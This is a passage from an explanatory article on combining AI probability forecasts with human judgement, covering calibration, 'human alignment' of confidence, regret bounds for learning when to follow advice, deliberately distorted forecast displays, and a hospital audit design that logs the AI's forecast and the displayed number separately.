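This reasoning assumes that accuracy depends only on the number people see, not on the mixture of cases behind it. To test the predictions, the researchers had 2,000 new participants each judge eight statements under each of five designs.

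| Who decides, and what people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides clear cases, people see the forecast for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides clear cases, people see only the average for the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the forecast | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see only the overall average | 67.3% | 68.9% |

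The predictions were close, though people without individual forecasts did somewhat better than expected, probably because statements the AI is confident about are also easier for people.

Forecasts clearly helped people who decided every case. But when the AI decided the clear cases itself, showing people its forecasts for the rest added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. A statistical rule that used both the AI's forecast and the person's stated probability reached 75.3%, so a better way of combining them could have added little.

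People have less to add to newer models' accuracy. Using the human data from 2024, Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the best design for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which was right 86.4% of the time on its own. The best design would still give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people decided every statement after seeing Sol's forecasts, the predicted accuracy would be 83.0%. This assumes that people would respond to Sol's forecasts as participants did to GPT-4o's.

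The AI in the experiment had no stake in the answers, so a hospital can't copy this design directly if a drug company supplies the model. The hospital would again need its own software to pick the drug from audited forecasts, and the company could still choose which forecasts to make vague.

### Why a calibrated number can be hard to use

The failures described so far come from how people reason. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, show that even a sensible person can make poor decisions with a calibrated forecast. They assume such a person follows a *monotone* rule. If the doctor would prescribe the company's drug at given levels of their own confidence and the AI's, they would still prescribe it if either or both levels were higher.

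The following invented record of 200 patients shows how this can go wrong. The AI is calibrated, because the bacteria are susceptible in 50 of the 100 patients to whom it gives a 50% chance and in 70 of the 100 to whom it gives 70%. The doctor's confidence is also informative, because the bacteria are susceptible in 65 of the 100 patients for whom it is high and in 55 of the 100 for whom it is low.

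| Doctor's confidence | AI's forecast | Patients | Susceptible | Better drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 50 | 10 | Standard |
| High | 50% | 50 | 40 | Company's |
| Low | 70% | 50 | 45 | Company's |
| High | 70% | 50 | 25 | Standard |

This could happen if the sign that makes the doctor confident is good news in one kind of patient and bad news in another. Choosing the better drug in every row earns 145 units, but no monotone rule can do this, because a doctor who prescribes the company's drug in the second row must also prescribe it in the fourth. The best monotone rule earns 140. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that such cases exist even when the AI's forecast is the true probability given everything in its data.

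Their remedy is a condition called *human alignment*, which concerns confidence and has nothing to do with shared goals. Write h for the doctor's confidence before seeing the advice and b for the AI's forecast. The chance of the outcome must never fall when both rise:

P(y = 1 | h, b) ≤ P(y = 1 | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

If this holds exactly, some monotone rule makes the best possible use of the two numbers. If it holds with an error of α, some monotone rule still comes close, losing at most 1.3α per patient under the doctor's usual utilities, or 0.065 when α is 0.05.

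An AI can achieve alignment by being multicalibrated, with the doctor's confidence levels as the groups. This is the same as cross-calibration with a doctor who reports a level instead of a probability. If forecasts are calibrated within every level, then P(y = 1 | h, b) = b, which rises with b and doesn't depend on h. In the record above, the AI would forecast 20%, 80%, 90% and 50% for the four rows, and the doctor could earn all 145 units by applying the usual 60% threshold to the forecast. The doctor has to report a confidence level first, because the AI's forecast depends on it.

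Alignment by itself is a weaker requirement. The earlier model that forecast 60% for everyone failed cross-calibration but is perfectly aligned, because susceptible bacteria were more common when the doctor's own forecast was high. A sensible doctor could learn to use the company's drug only when their own forecast is high.

The evidence from real decisions is limited. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez compared four tasks in which people received a classifier's advice. People tended to make better decisions on tasks where the classifier's confidence values were more closely aligned. Four tasks are too few to rule out other explanations, such as some tasks being easier to get right with help.

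### Learning when to follow the advisor

A good rule helps a doctor only if the doctor can find it. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) ask how much a decision-maker loses while learning such a rule from experience. They assume that the outcome shows how either action would have turned out, as with lab cultures for infections.

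Their measure is *regret*, the total utility lost over T cases compared with always using the best rule. Let H be the number of confidence levels the person uses and B the number of different forecasts the AI can send. The table omits constant factors.

| Situation | Regret after T cases |
|---|---|
| No alignment | At least √(H·B·T) in the worst case, for any way of learning |
| Perfect alignment | At most √(H·T·log T) |
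| Perfect alignment and few confidence levels compared with T | At most √(T·log T) |

With alignment, the person needs to learn only one threshold for each level of their own confidence, such as "when I'm doubtful, use the company's drug if the AI forecasts more than 70%", whereas otherwise they may have to learn separately what to do for every combination of their own confidence and the AI's. Every past case at a given level of their confidence helps them set the threshold for that level, because they can calculate how well any threshold would have worked in that case.

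The bound with alignment therefore doesn't depend on B, the number of possible forecasts. If the AI switches from steps of 10% to whole percentages, B rises from 11 to 101 and the worst-case minimum without alignment triples, but the bound with alignment stays the same. If the AI sends only two or three different messages, the log T factor can cancel this advantage.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues also tested a learning algorithm on data from two experiments with people. When alignment was imperfect but a weaker version of it held, an algorithm that assumed perfect alignment still had lower regret than one that made no such assumption. The learner was software using people's recorded confidence, so the test doesn't show that doctors would learn faster.

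### Distorting the forecast on purpose

If people give a forecast too little weight, a designer could exaggerate it to compensate. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tried this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, using four yes-or-no tasks on paintings, city photographs, sarcasm and incomes. Participants answered, saw the advice and could then revise their answer. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, which was about 80% accurate and roughly calibrated.

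In the first round, people changed their answers only about half the time. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 76% for paintings and from 70% to 74% for incomes, but stayed below the advice's accuracy in all four tasks. The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions and used it to choose a new display. With A for the log-odds of the original advice, the displayed log-odds have the same sign as A and a size of

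α|A| + β

where α and β are zero or more. For illustration, α = 1 and β = 1 would turn 60% into 80% and 80% into 92%, without changing which answer the advice favours. In tests with new participants, advice that looked more confident than it should have been led to better final answers.

People in these experiments got no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to notice the exaggeration. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what might happen if they did notice it. For the fact-checking task, a designer who expected people to keep responding in the same way would show 100% for every forecast of 75% or more and 0% for every forecast of 32% or less, and would expect 74.7% accuracy. Once people had learned what the displayed numbers meant, accuracy would be 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for honest forecasts, because the distortion would then only hide information.

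A different aim can call for the opposite distortion. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people learn better judgement from an AI and keep it afterwards. In the experiment, 300 beginners estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They judged 100 images with feedback, practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, and then judged new images without it.

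One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. A second group saw a recalibrated version, which was usually close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the AI's yes-or-no answers. Only the first group became better calibrated. Its calibration error (the average squared gap) fell by about a third from 0.063, while the other groups' errors barely changed. According to the fitted curves, when a typical member of the first group answered 90%, the true frequency was about two-thirds before practice and 77% afterwards.

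Accuracy rose by three or four points in every group, with no clear difference between them. So people who saw the cautious display mainly learned to be less extreme, with little sign that it helped them recognise cancer. The experiment also doesn't show that cautious numbers improve decisions while the AI is present, which is what the exaggerated numbers were meant to do. Before choosing a display, a hospital would have to decide whether it wants people to learn to be less extreme or to make better decisions while the AI is present.

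### Auditing the forecast and the display separately

A display that corrects for human error fails an ordinary calibration test. With the illustrative formula above, the display would show 77% for a patient whose calibrated forecast is 55%, a gap of 22 points. An auditor who had only the displayed numbers could not tell this correction from a company inflating its forecasts to sell more of its drug.

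The effect could also be the same. A doctor who takes 77% at face value prescribes the company's drug, which yields 0.55 on average, when the standard drug would have yielded 0.6. The formula pushes forecasts away from 50%, but this doctor's threshold is 60%, so a forecast between the two can be pushed over the threshold. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use.

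A hospital that still wants to adjust what doctors see could record both the AI's forecast and the number shown on screen for each patient. None of these studies tested this proposal as a way of auditing an advisor. Agarwal and colleagues did separate the two numbers when they showed people one of three levels, but both were calibrated.

1. The supplier's model sends its forecast to the hospital's log, and the calibration audit uses only this number.
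2. The hospital's own software converts the forecast into a display by a fixed, written rule, and logs the result. The supplier has no control over the rule, and doctors know that it exists.
3. The hospital judges the display by the prescriptions that follow. It randomly assigns patients to the plain or the adjusted display and compares the doctor's average utility.
4. It repeats the comparison after some months, because doctors may have learned to discount the adjusted numbers.

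An 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.05 per patient, at the usual 5% significance level, requires up to about 1,600 patients for each display. A gain of 0.02 requires up to 9,800. Both figures may be too low if a few doctors treat most of the patients, since each doctor's habits affect many cases.

The hospital can use the same log to check how well doctors use the advice, by comparing the results of the doctor's first choice, the best response to the logged forecast and the final prescription. If the final prescriptions have worse results than the best responses would have had, doctors lose more by overriding the forecasts than they gain from their own observations. The hospital could then tell them which kinds of override tend to fail.

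An AI that is cross-calibrated with the doctor's stated confidence makes some of this unnecessary, because the doctor can use its forecasts directly and they pass the calibration test without a second number. But an overconfident doctor will still override these forecasts too often, and will count the same evidence twice when they do.
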